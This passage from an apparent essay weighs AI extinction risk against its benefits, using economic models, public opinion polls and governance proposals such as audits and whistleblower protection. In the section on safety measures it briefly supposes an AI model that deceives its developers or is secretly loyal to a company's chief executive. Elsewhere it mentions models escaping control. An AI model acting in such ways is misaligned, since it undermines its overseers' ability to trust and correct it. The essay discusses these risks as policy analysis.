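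The model also leaves out the other catastrophes. If AI brings a 5% chance of a permanent dictatorship that is 0.6 times as bad as extinction, that is equivalent to a 3% risk of extinction. Subtracting it from the 4.9% in the table leaves room for an actual extinction risk of only 1.9%. Mass unemployment would matter too, because if the owners of AI took most of the new income, everyone else would face the same risk of death for a much smaller reward.

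Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, reaches a far more permissive result by counting only people now alive. They have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they might live another 1,400 years. Launching it would then increase life expectancy if:

**(1 − risk of extinction) × 1,400 years > 40 years**

This holds for any risk below about 97%. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be about 33%. When Bostrom allows for safety research that makes a later launch less risky, the best delay is usually a few years at most, unless the risk is very high and research is slow. Bostrom favours moving quickly to very capable AI and then pausing briefly before full use, but warns that badly run pauses could do more harm than good.

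The 97% figure follows from simple arithmetic, but it is a poor guide to what people alive today would accept. In the comments on an online copy of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, a critic objected that ordinary people also want their children to thrive and the world to continue. A sum of life-years leaves those wishes out. Someone replied in the paper's defense that it studies one moral outlook, which might form part of a more plausible view. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström called the accelerationism he saw in the paper "abhorrent".

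Faster growth could also reduce the total risk of extinction. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes a model by Aschenbrenner in which a larger economy is more dangerous each year, but faster growth makes people rich enough to spend heavily on safety sooner, so humanity faces fewer dangerous years. This holds only if people shift their spending to safety as they get richer and the danger doesn't rise faster than their willingness to pay for safety.

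Society could also develop AI and pay to make it safer. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from the $10 million that US agencies typically assign to a life. Avoiding a 1% chance of death is then worth $100,000 per person, more than a year of American GDP per head. In most of the paper's scenarios, spending at least 1% of GDP each year was justified even with no weight given to future generations. The exceptions combined a low risk with spending that did little to reduce it. For the United States, 1% of GDP is nearly $300 billion a year, more than a hundred times the charitable funding for AI safety that Manifund counted in 2026.

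### How much risk people would accept

Economists' models show what people should accept if they hold certain values, but not whether people actually hold those values. In a survey of 933 Australians, 94% expected AI systems to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, where the chance of dying is about 1 in 30 million per flight. The University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026) adds that experts' estimates of AI risk are at least 4,000 times higher than that standard.

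These answers suggest that the public would reject the gambles in Jones's and Bostrom's models, but they don't prove it. People named the standard they expected, but the reported result doesn't show that they considered what they would have to give up to get it. Airline passengers can expect a safe flight without giving up their holiday, but someone told that a safer path for AI would delay a cure for their own cancer by ten years might accept more risk. The chance of dying on one flight is also hard to compare with the chance that everybody dies.

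No large survey seems to have offered people Jones's choice between a stated risk of extinction and stated gains in income and health. His model suggests that the answers would vary with wealth, because poor people gain more from extra income and so have more reason to gamble.

### What people want governments to do

Most Americans want AI development to slow down, but fewer want it to stop. In September 2026, Quinnipiac University gave adults four options for US companies. Thirty percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted companies to slow down. A CBS News poll that month also found more support for slowing than for stopping. In the Associated Press's October poll, 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow. About three-quarters of Democrats chose "too fast",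 compared with about half of Republicans.

Regulation is even more popular. In the Quinnipiac poll, 91% thought it important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI. When the question included the cost of slower development, 86% would still make companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and only 9% were opposed. The question did not include the possibility that China would take the lead or that enforcement would require surveillance. The 77% who wanted companies to slow down or stop might split over those costs.

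Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran a survey experiment in December 2025 with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Participants saw pairs of complete plans for regulating AI at work, in policing or in war, and had to choose between them. The plans differed in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international.

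People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a plan that put safety first than one that put innovation first. The preferences for government control and international rules were about a quarter as strong. People favored safety over innovation in every country, though in China the difference could be due to chance.

The results are less encouraging for a worldwide halt. Chinese participants preferred national rules, and Americans had no clear preference between national and international ones. Scher and colleagues' treaty depends most on these two countries. The experiment also defined safety broadly, so a person who chose it could have been thinking of workplace surveillance or biased policing rather than extinction.

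### Measures that serve several rankings

People who disagree about severity can still support a measure that lowers several risks at once. If a policy cut the chances of extinction and dictatorship by half a percentage point each, with few drawbacks, it would be worth adopting no matter how much worse someone considers one outcome than the other.

The measures that UQ News (2026) recommends for Australia come close to this. They are compulsory safety tests for the most advanced systems, independent audits, reports of serious incidents and protection for whistleblowers. A good auditor might find a model that deceives its developers or one that is secretly loyal to the company's chief executive. A whistleblower could expose a hidden accident or a planned coup. Tests can show whether a model would help a terrorist make a pathogen. About nine in ten Australians said such safeguards would make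 them trust AI more.

Even these measures have limits. An auditor who answers to the government is unlikely to stop that government from misusing AI. Audits also do little about mass unemployment or gradual disempowerment, which could happen even if every model works as intended. UQ News argues that AI will spread when people have good reason to trust it. If so, making AI safer could bring job losses and dependence sooner.

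### Whether public rankings should bind policy

The simplest argument for following the public is that everyone bears the risk. Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery, but a surgeon needs the patient's consent, and nobody can opt out of a catastrophe that kills everyone. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agreed it would be safe and it had "strong public buy-in".

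Leaving the decision to AI developers is hard to defend on these grounds. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, finds that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but that selfish people who value their own survival should accept a higher risk. Elites more broadly may also differ from the public. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people with high incomes, advanced education and professional jobs favoured safety less strongly than others. They also argue that people are more likely to trust and obey rules that match their preferences.

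Consent is a limited guide, though. A majority vote to build superintelligence would still expose the minority to a danger they had rejected, and a vote to delay it would deny sick people treatments they might have accepted the risk to get. People in other countries would have no say in a national vote, even though a takeover or a pandemic would reach them too.

The argument against binding policy to public opinion starts with how little most people know about these risks. The median estimate of extinction risk fell about 600,000-fold when researchers changed the question format and gave examples of rare events. If a government multiplied either estimate by the severity of the outcome, its policy would depend on how the survey was designed.

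Moral judgements can be unstable too, as Schubert and colleagues' experiments on extinction showed. A law that followed one poll might have to change after the next. Polls also leave out people who don't exist yet, who would lose most from extinction or a permanent dictatorship. But counting their interests wouldn't always favour caution, since in Jones's model they gain a great deal if AI lets every generation live longer.

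Experts have some of the same weaknesses, and knowing how a model might escape control doesn't help them judge how bad a dictatorship would be compared with extinction. The public has a much stronger claim to decide that question than to estimate the probabilities.

A government could therefore ask experts how much a policy would change each risk and ask citizens which changes they would accept. Rather than follow a quick poll, it could invite a randomly chosen group to hear both sides over several days, then ask how much extra risk of permanent dictatorship they would accept to cut the risk of extinction by two percentage points. The group would still exclude future people, but the exercise would measure a considered severity ratio, which existing polls do not.
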